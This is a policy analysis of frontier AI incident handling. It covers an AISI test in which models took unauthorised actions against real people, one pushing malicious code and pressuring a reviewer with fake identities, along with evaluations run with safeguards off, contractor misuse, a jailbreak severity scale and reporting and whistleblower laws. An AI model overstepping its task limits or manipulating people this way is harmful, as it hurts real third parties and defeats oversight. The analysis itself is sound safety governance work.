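Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a problem in its own testing much sooner. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

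Irregular's environments had internet access by mistake, but AISI had deliberately allowed it in its own tests so that the models could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers, as trusted testers can. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security staff received an alert about unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

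AISI could act quickly because it was watching its own network. But the alert came from general security monitoring rather than from anyone watching the test, and the unauthorised activity had begun on July 25. AISI acknowledged that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Before publishing its account on August 4, AISI notified GitHub, the software-sharing site where much of the activity took place, and worked with the company to inform the users involved. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said several attempts had failed only narrowly.

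In this case the evaluator, AISI, published the incident itself. AISI doesn't sell any of the models it tested, so it had less reason than a developer to play down what they did. It did have a reason to play down flaws in its own set-up, but it listed several of its own mistakes. Anthropic later took a similar view of the model's conduct and judged it severe, as Arghire (2026) reported in October in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

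### Testing with the safeguards switched off

Irregular's and AISI's tests had the same basic weakness. To measure how well a model can attack a computer, an evaluator has to switch off the classifiers that would block the attempt. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its first three incidents, but with those classifiers running, the tests would have measured the classifiers more than the model.

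Once the safeguards are off, protection depends only on the tester, who has to seal the environment, tell the model what it may attack, and watch what it does. At Irregular, the environment was open and the instructions didn't limit where the model could look. Nobody stopped the runs, although each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which was plenty of time for someone watching to step in.

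An employee of an evaluator may have access to a model that will help with almost any attack, so controls on individual accounts matter more at an evaluator than at an ordinary customer.

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, the company admitted that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but in general it had run automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and asked every organisation that runs them with reduced safeguards to commit to new practices:

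- Run the test in an isolated environment, by default with no internet access, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
- Confirm that the model can complete the task by legitimate means, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to go looking elsewhere.
- State what the model may and may not touch as an instruction, not as a description of the environment.
- Monitor the run live, and stop it and alert a person if the model goes outside the limits.

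Outside tests have since resumed under these practices. Most of the four practices would have helped in July, but they are commitments by the partner, and a partner that wrongly believes its environment is sealed will honestly report that it is. The check before each evaluation is therefore probably the most valuable. Vetted customers also use Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and at the end of August Anthropic was still writing similar practices for them.

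The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers and test its behaviour. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use disabled both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the logging of flagged requests. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had access.

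Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it had a model reread them. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and most of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might be dual use. The missing safeguards seem to have done little or no harm, but for eleven months Anthropic had no working system that would have detected such harm.

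The same article reports a separate case that Anthropic learned about from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models, including Mythos Preview, for things outside their assigned work. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. This may be the incident involving a forum group that Bloomberg reported that month, since both involved a contractor and about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, but The Next Web doesn't connect the two.

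### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2022, months before OpenAI released GPT-4, its partner Microsoft tested an early version of the model on Bing users in India. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release, but Microsoft reportedly ran the test without the board's approval.

Semafor noted in February 2023 that Microsoft had not at first revealed that it had tested its new chatbot in India. Later that year, in a statement prepared for the British government, Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them for several models, including GPT-4. That may well be true of GPT-4's public release in 2023, but Microsoft's description of the board did not indicate that an earlier test might have skipped its review.

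Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the allegation public in The New York Times in June 2024. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft confirmed that the tests had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

The New Yorker returned to the case in April 2026 with an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that the users didn't know they were in one. It is unclear what became of the board after 2023.

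The board could review only what the companies brought to it. Microsoft ran Bing and held the records of what its users saw, so OpenAI depended on Microsoft for much of its information about the test. A former OpenAI employee told the public about the missing approval more than a year after the test.

### Fuller logs and confidential code

These cases suggest that developers should keep more records for longer. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months later. If it had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, as it normally does with customers' data, it could not have found the incident.

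Partners have good reasons to want less logging. A security team's prompts may contain the company's private code and a list of unrepaired flaws, which would be very useful to a thief. The developer storing the prompts may also be a competitor. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* reported in June that Microsoft had limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule, even though it sells Claude to customers.

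Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1 and planned to introduce it in stages from the autumn. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the logs for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins and send any warning to the customer, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. According to The Stack, OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

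Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives December 31, 2026, as the end date for this arrangement on Bedrock. The live classifiers still run, but for now there may be nobody looking for patterns across these customers' sessions.

Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including Wells Fargo and other large banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautions that this was a self-selected group of large buyers. Their main concern was who would see their data, and they had little reason to ask for a design that would expose their own misconduct.

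Sending the warning to the employer makes sense when an employee acts alone, because the employer knows what the employee was supposed to be doing and can take away a laptop or a login the same day. But it works badly if the employer is responsible for the misuse, since a manager who ordered staff to use Claude for something the developer forbids may also be able to decide what happens to the warning. Even an honest company may prefer to deal with an embarrassing case quietly.

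One compromise is to keep logs of who used which model, when and how much for longer than the prompts, which reveal far more. Google Cloud already keeps some usage data, such as the amount of text processed, for OpenAI customers who have no data retention. Records like these could show that an account was suddenly running all night, but not what the employee asked for.

Tests with the safeguards off should also be logged more fully than ordinary work, and logging them often puts less confidential information at risk. The networks in Irregular's tests were fictional, so a complete transcript should not have exposed any customer's code. A leaked log would do much more harm to a bank searching its own login system for flaws, so the bank has a stronger case for keeping the records itself.

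## Rating how serious a safeguard bypass is

A good log may show who bypassed a model's safeguards and what they asked for, but people still have to judge how serious the bypass is, starting with the partner that finds it. If the partner rates a minor bypass too high, a useful model may be taken offline unnecessarily. If it rates a serious one too low, its report may wait in a queue while criminals find the same technique.

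There will always be another bypass, so treating every one as an emergency wouldn't work. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains.

When Amazon's researchers made their finding that month, the industry had no agreed scale for rating it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, quotes Anthropic calling the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and the administration stressing that it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". These descriptions cover how broadly the technique worked and who reported it, but not how much damage an attacker could do with it.

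Anthropic has since promised to notify US officials when it identifies "significant" jailbreaks. Outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps that promise until people agree on what counts as significant.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. These partners include the company whose finding started the dispute. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes.

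| Axis | What the reviewer judges | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 if it adds nothing to what attackers already have | 4 if it produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | 0 if it works on a single flaw | Many different targets or tasks |
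| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full marks if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

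Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using AI models. If a bypass took a week of expert prompting but produced an attack that few human hackers could write, it would score high for capability gain and low for ease. A bypass that worked first time but only explained what a beginner's textbook covers would score the opposite.

Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain. If a model writes ten exploits and only one works, the attacker may need expertise to identify it. Anthropic reasons that the model has not replaced an expert in that case.

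The discoverability score depends partly on what the reporter does. Telling only the developer helps keep the score low, while posting the technique online raises it to the maximum. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intermediate level for techniques that a tester could find with standard red-teaming effort.

This score can also change as attackers improve, because a technique that once took months of specialist work may soon take much less. CNAS reports that a new attack method published in February 2026 made jailbreaks easier to find, and that in April AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours.

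### From four scores to one rating

The reviewer adds the four scores, and the total puts the jailbreak in one of five bands: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each band is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. According to Mitchell, Anthropic's example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Its example of CJS-0 is an attack on a database that common tutorials already teach.

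Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit". One possible reading is that expected harm depends on the product of the capability gain, the breadth, the ease and the number of people who can get the technique. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so adding scores is reasonable if each extra point means several times more harm.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, meaning it gives attackers nothing new, Anthropic stops scoring and rates it CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. If the scores were simply added, a well-known, easy and broad technique that produced only textbook information could still get a high total from the other three axes.

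This makes the difference between 0 and 1 for capability gain matter much more than the difference between 1 and 2. Once a reviewer decides that the gain is even slightly above zero, the scores on the other three axes all count, so one small disagreement about the gain could move a broad, easy and public technique by several bands.

The total is a floor. Reviewers can use their discretion to raise the final rating but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of good reasons to raise it:

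- The model produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to fix.
- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with another unresolved finding.

The rule stops a developer from playing down a high total, but it is unclear whether a reviewer may use the same discretion after a zero for capability gain has ended the scoring.

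### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic's example of why existing tools matter is Log4Shell, a flaw in a component that Java programs use to keep logs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over a huge number of servers.

In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, someone jailbreaks an AI model in December 2021 and gets it to find the Log4Shell vulnerability, which no other tool or model can find at the time. The capability gain is large, and the jailbreak is severe. Even if the technique worked on nothing else and so scored zero for breadth, a reviewer could raise the rating because the vulnerability was new, critical and in widely deployed software.

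Now suppose somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and gets the same answer. The model has done the same thing as before, but the jailbreak rates CJS-0 because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the attacker has gained nothing.

A CJS rating therefore needs a date, so that nobody later judges a partner's report by tools that didn't exist when the partner made it. The date matters little in Amazon's case, because Anthropic ran its comparison tests within weeks of the finding.

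### Scoring Amazon's finding twice

The table below scores Amazon's finding according to each side's account. The scores are illustrative, not official, and the table uses words where the public evidence is too limited to support a number.

| Axis | On Anthropic's account | On the administration's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | 0, because less capable models could produce the same results | 3 or 4, because the workaround opened Mythos's full hacking abilities |
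| Breadth | Low: flaws in several programs, but only one kind of help | Low if officials meant only the tasks in Amazon's report, higher if they meant more |
| Ease of weaponisation | Medium: an ordinary request, then several manual steps | The same |
| Discoverability | Medium: Amazon had not published the technique, but others could have come across it | The same |
| Result | CJS-0 | Well above CJS-0 |

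The main evidence on ease of weaponisation is Katie Moussouris's description of a "multistep and manual" process, which Willison (2026) quotes and no official has publicly disputed. Discoverability is harder to score under Anthropic's criteria. Amazon reported its work privately, which suggests a low score, but the wording was so ordinary that a programmer might have used it by accident, which suggests a high one.

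The two accounts may also differ on breadth, since "full hacking abilities" would presumably cover many tasks. But breadth affects the rating only if the capability gain is above zero. On Anthropic's account of that gain, the finding would still rate CJS-0 even if an official persuaded the company that the technique was broad, easy and obvious.

Anthropic and the officials seem to disagree over capability gain because they scored different things. Anthropic scored the answers that Amazon's researchers obtained, while the officials seem to have scored what the same technique might have obtained from Fable 5 with harder code. Anthropic's approach better fits its own definition, which refers to how far "a single successful jailbreak" takes an attacker. But a government deciding whether to act also has to consider what an attacker might try next.

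An independent team could settle this by using Amazon's technique on difficult, unpublished flaws, giving the same flaws to other available models, and comparing the results. If Fable 5 found flaws that the others missed, the capability gain would be above zero and the officials would have been at least partly right.

The rating could be raised at Anthropic's discretion. One of its reasons for raising a rating is that the bypass relied on a basic ability of the model, which would be true here if Moussouris was right that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. Anthropic's new classifier weakens the case for a higher rating.

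### The axes proposed by CNAS

CNAS published its own four axes for rating jailbreaks on June 26, a few days before Anthropic outlined its scale. Universality is whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one field, or many prompts across several fields. Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task on its own. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting answers are, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

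Unlocks are close to CNAS's capability gain axis, because that axis has already available capabilities at the bottom. CNAS's diffusion axis covers much of what Anthropic calls discoverability. But CNAS doesn't propose a way to add the axes together, and a low score on one doesn't cancel the others, so some findings would be rated quite differently under the two schemes.

| Finding | CJS | CNAS axes |
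| --- | --- | --- |
| A public prompt that works in many fields but gives only information anyone can look up | CJS-0 | Low for unlocks, but at or near the top for universality and diffusion |
| A bypass that gives serious help with biological weapons but none with hacking | CJS-0, because the scale covers only cybersecurity | High for unlocks |
| A bypass that gets expert hacking help in one exchange but fails during long tasks | High for capability gain | High for unlocks, but low for depth |

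For the public prompt, Anthropic's answer is better for deciding whether to take the model offline today, because the prompt gives nobody anything they didn't already have. CNAS's axes are more useful for anticipating future risk, because if the prompt also works on the developer's next, stronger model, that model's answers may no longer be harmless.

Anthropic's draft lacks a separate measure of depth, meaning how much of an attack the model will carry out after a bypass. A model that writes one exploit and then refuses to continue is much less useful to an attacker than one that works through a whole intrusion. Breadth partly reflects depth, since Anthropic notes that a broad technique is more likely to work at every step of an attack, but testers can measure depth on its own. According to CNAS, AISI took hours to develop a single-exchange jailbreak of Fable 5 and days to extend it to longer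 agentic tasks.

CNAS wants the government to match its response to the severity of the bypass. For example, it could have the developer patch the specific technique used, fix the safeguards more generally, restrict access to people with verified identities, or cut off public access. In June, the government's first formal step resulted in the most drastic of these outcomes, the loss of public access.

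### Developers grading their own products

A developer usually decides how serious a jailbreak of its own model is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers often use unpublished criteria, so one company may give its top rating to a finding that another considers minor. Developers also advertise how well their models withstand attack, which gives them a reason to understate how serious a successful attack is. They may also worry that a written record of a serious risk could help someone prove negligence in a lawsuit.

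Gleave has seen some of this directly, because FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that the developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. This is one organisation's experience, and a tester may overrate its own findings. Still, an unknown researcher probably has less chance of winning these arguments than a tester with good contacts.

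The CJS draft helps with the secrecy, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it for that reason. It does less about the conflict of interest, because the rule against lowering a rating applies only after somebody has calculated the total, and the developer can still choose a low score on each axis. A developer that decides the capability gain is zero doesn't have to score anything else.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeal to an independent expert, who would judge the finding against the developer's published criteria. The developer could overrule the expert only with approval from its leadership, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. A developer that kept overruling its experts would damage its reputation. In the longer term, they want an outside clearinghouse to grade findings.

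Outside graders can have a stake in the rating too. FAR.AI could gain work from a system that relies more on independent testing, and a grader that depends on developers for access to their models may not want to annoy them. A partner that competes with the developer may benefit if people think the developer's model is dangerous. An appeal needs a judge who wouldn't gain or lose much from the result, though the judge doesn't have to be perfectly neutral.

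People also disagree about who should maintain the scale. Resilient Cyber argues that the scale will lack credibility if it belongs to the companies whose models it rates, and that it should move to a body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. OWASP is already developing a broader score for AI flaws, called AIVSS. The writer acknowledges a bias as one of AIVSS's founding members, but the others include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

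In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). If the members adopt it, a partner could use one set of terms with several developers. But the forum's members are the developers, so a shared scale wouldn't by itself remove their interest in low scores.

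### Which models to compare

The choice of comparison models can decide the rating. Suppose a jailbroken model finds a flaw that one of five other models can find. A reviewer who tests all five will probably conclude that the jailbreak adds nothing, but a reviewer who leaves out the model that finds the flaw will conclude that the jailbreak adds a lot.

The result also depends on how the reviewer runs the comparison. A weaker model may find the flaw if the reviewer points it to the right file, but not if it has to search a million lines of code. If the reviewer gives the weaker model more hints or more attempts than the jailbroken one had, the capability gain will look smaller than it is.

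A deeper problem is that the least protected model can set the baseline for rating bypasses of all the others. FAR.AI subtitled its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". If one widely available model helps attackers freely, a bypass that gets the same help from a well-protected model scores zero. If every developer weakened its safeguards, CJS ratings would fall across the industry even though the danger had increased.

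Anthropic could fairly reply that the scale measures what one jailbreak adds, not how safe the world is. The help attackers can get elsewhere should still worry officials, but it isn't a reason to treat one company's bypass as an emergency.

Developers can make the comparison harder to manipulate by publishing a standard list of models and test conditions before anyone reports a jailbreak. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, tests four leading models under equal conditions and compares how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. That cost is useful evidence of how hard a model is to jailbreak, but it doesn't measure whether the attacker gains anything new.

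### How precise a score can be

A severity score can look like a measurement even when it partly reflects judgement. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an older score, from 0 to 10, that gives 25% of the weight to the share of developers affected, 15% to the share of models, 30% to the share of subjects the technique works on and 30% to how dangerous the answers are. Suppose a technique works on three of five developers' models, 12 of 30 models in total and half of the subjects. If a reviewer rates the danger at 0.5 out of 1, the score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.15), or 5.1. If another reviewer rates the danger at 0.7, the score is 5.7. The result also depends on the weights, which somebody had to choose.

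Anthropic's five bands are coarser, so they give less of this false precision, although a small disagreement can still move a finding into a different band. But 0DIN's score includes the number of developers affected, which Anthropic's axes leave out. A partner needs this number to decide how many companies to warn.

Software security has had a similar problem for years. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as a model for its scale, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations came to rely on this score to decide which flaws to repair first, even though it doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has now replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a decision process that considers more of the circumstances.

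The CJS axes have the same gap. They don't cover whether criminals are already using a jailbreak, although Anthropic mentions active attacks on power grids or banks when it describes the most severe class. They also don't cover what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot. A developer can't know every customer's set-up, so customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, because most never made that adjustment with CVSS.

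Partners can reduce these problems by reporting the overall band along with the score on each axis, the comparison models and any sign of active use. In June, officials and Anthropic would then have seen that they mainly disagreed about capability gain, and could have argued about a test instead of whether the finding was "narrow".

### Independent reproduction

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations of it, and test it on models from across the industry before rating it. Developers would then no longer grade themselves or choose the comparison models. The repeated tests would also help check whether a finding depends on one lucky answer.

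The government may not be neutral either. In June it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models, and an agency could choose unfavourable comparisons as easily as a company could. Publishing the method, and as much of the result as is safe, would help outsiders notice biased comparisons. Letting the developer appeal would also help.

Reproduction also takes time. The 90-minute deadline that officials reportedly set in June would have been too short for a serious comparison on difficult code. Somebody would still have to give a provisional rating on the first day, often the partner that found the problem. The draft's rules favour starting low, because a reviewer can raise a CJS rating later but can't use discretion to lower it, although an unexplained threat is a reason for caution and so for a high initial rating. Anthropic's draft doesn't yet explain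 how to handle a rating based on a few hours of evidence.

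## What laws and voluntary commitments require to be reported, and by whom

A partner company that finds a jailbreak usually has no legal duty to report it, even if it rates the jailbreak critical. US laws on frontier AI require reports only from developers, and mostly only after someone has been hurt. The EU's rules cover more kinds of incident but also put the main duty on the company that provides the model.

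### Four sets of rules

Of the three state laws on frontier AI, only California's SB 53 is in force as of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
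| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
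| If life is at imminent risk | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same | No separate rule |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state reporting deadlines start at different times. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. New York's *Section 1422* (2026) gives them 72 hours, which can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois also uses the reasonable-belief test.

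All three states define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the enacted laws, every frontier developer must report incidents, but the fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Summaries often describe the reporting duties as applying only to large developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) does for California and The Legal Examiner does for Illinois.

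### What counts as an incident in the three states

The three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
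- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

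The definition leaves out risks from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the only other source is another foundation model (the laws' term for a broadly trained AI model with many uses). Anthropic's draft severity scale does count other models as existing sources, so a jailbreak that adds nothing on that scale could still matter under these laws.

California's law probably didn't require a report on Amazon's finding, the use of a contractor's login in April, or the July test incidents at Irregular and Britain's AI Security Institute. Nobody has reported a death or injury from any of them, and the public accounts don't describe a model deceiving its developer in the way the law's definition requires.

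Outsiders can't check whether a developer reported one anyway, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

### The clause that New York dropped

New York came close to requiring reports of misuse. An early draft of a bill on the State Senate website listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a type of safety incident. The developer would have had to report such an incident within 72 hours if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

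Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists unauthorised use among the incidents that developers would have to disclose under the signed version. In March 2026 the state replaced its definition of a reportable incident with California's but kept its 72-hour reporting deadline. California allows 15 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

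Under the older wording, Anthropic would have had to consider whether it had to report the April incident. This wouldn't have been obvious, since the group reportedly used Mythos Preview only for harmless tasks. But an unknown group's access to a model that can find serious flaws is arguably evidence of increased risk, whatever the group has done so far.

The early draft also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to someone else in return for access to its models. The replacement text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no such clause. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or company was responsible for the harm. A developer could therefore still blame a partner for an incident that the partner had no duty to report.

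### The EU's wider definition

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

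In draft guidance on other AI systems, the European Commission (2025) quotes a definition of a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, so the model need not be the only cause. The harms are the death of even one person, serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

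The code of practice for general-purpose models sets fixed deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that signed its safety chapter has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten days for a death, and 15 days for most other serious harm. It then sends updates until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The breach category explicitly includes theft of model weights, even if nobody is injured.

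The code is voluntary, but developers can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, under a provision quoted by Mishcon de Reya. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed the code, and Meta refused. Amazon and Microsoft signed as providers of their own models, so their signatures don't oblige them to report incidents involving Claude.

A developer may hesitate to file a report that a regulator or a victim's lawyer could use against it. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

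### What partners have to report under AI laws

None of the three state laws requires a partner to report a problem that it discovers or that its employee causes. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* notes that the direct obligations in Illinois fall on a small set of frontier developers. Some partners, including Google, are also frontier developers, but each has to report only incidents involving "its" frontier models. Anthropic is therefore responsible for reporting an incident involving Claude on Google's cloud.

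A partner in the EU can have duties of its own in two situations. First, if it modifies a model heavily enough, it may become a provider of the modified model. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold for the modification of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Second, if it uses a high-risk AI system, such as a safety component in a power grid, and identifies a serious incident, Article 26 of the Act requires it to immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. An engineer who asks Claude to check some code isn't normally using a high-risk system. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

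Putting the duty on developers makes some sense because they know their models best, can repair them, and are easier for a small state office to supervise than thousands of customers. But a partner may be the first to know about an incident, and sometimes the only one.

The partner's silence can therefore delay the legal deadline. Suppose a cloud host learns on Monday of an incident covered by New York's law but doesn't tell the developer until Friday. The developer's 72 hours to report would normally start on Friday. If the host never tells the developer, and the developer has no other evidence, the 72 hours may never start. A court might treat a contractor's knowledge as the developer's own if the contractor was acting on the developer's behalf, but that argument is much weaker for an investor or a customer.

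Developers can close part of this gap by contract. OpenAI's trusted-access terms, for example, require customers to notify the company immediately if they reasonably suspect unauthorised use. A customer that fails to do so may lose access or be sued, but it doesn't owe a government fine.

A partner's employee can also report voluntarily. All three states must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, but the report must explain why the incident qualifies. That will be hard for someone who has found a jailbreak that has hurt nobody. The agencies must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public.

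Partners don't necessarily learn what is reported, either, because nobody has to warn the cloud host or the other customers who use the affected model. California may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, and Illinois may pass them to a similar list of recipients. New York's office may share them with other government bodies.

### Whistleblowers at partner companies

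Laws in California and Illinois protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for telling certain officials or responsible colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk in the developer's activities, or about a breach of the same law. It also may not use a contract to stop them from reporting these problems.

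This protection binds only frontier developers. If an evaluator that trains no models of its own fires a tester for warning officials about Claude, the evaluator hasn't broken this part of either state's law.

It is less clear whether a developer could put a gagging clause in its contract with the evaluator. Neither state's definition of a covered employee specifies who the employer must be, so the tester could argue that the clause is unlawful. But the developer must tell covered employees about their rights, through notices in its own workplaces or in writing at least once a year, and a large developer must run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Those duties suggest the legislators were thinking mainly of the developer's own staff.

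California's whistleblower chapter covers slightly more when a partner is also a frontier developer. It includes dangers from a developer's storage or use of "a foundation model", which needn't be one the developer trained. A Google employee with the right responsibilities might therefore be protected when reporting that Google was storing Claude's weights dangerously, but probably not when reporting that Anthropic's safeguards were weak, because that danger comes from Anthropic's activities.

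General employment law fills some of the gaps. California already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place for people who aren't covered employees. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does the same with that state's Whistleblower Act. These laws could help an engineer whose manager orders the team to use a stolen login, but they offer less to one who reports a jailbreak, because a model's failure to refuse a request isn't necessarily illegal.

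New York's final text has no whistleblower section. The early draft would have barred contractors and subcontractors, as well as developers, from punishing staff who reported a serious risk. It also counted unpaid safety advisers as employees. New York's general whistleblower law still protects people who report dangerous practices by their own employer, but it may not cover a partner's employee who reports a danger in the developer's model.

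The EU has the broadest protection. Its whistleblower directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including the staff of contractors and suppliers, and it has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The report has to be about a breach of the Act, so an employee who reports a dangerous finding isn't protected if the developer has complied with its duties.

### Cybersecurity rules that bind the partner

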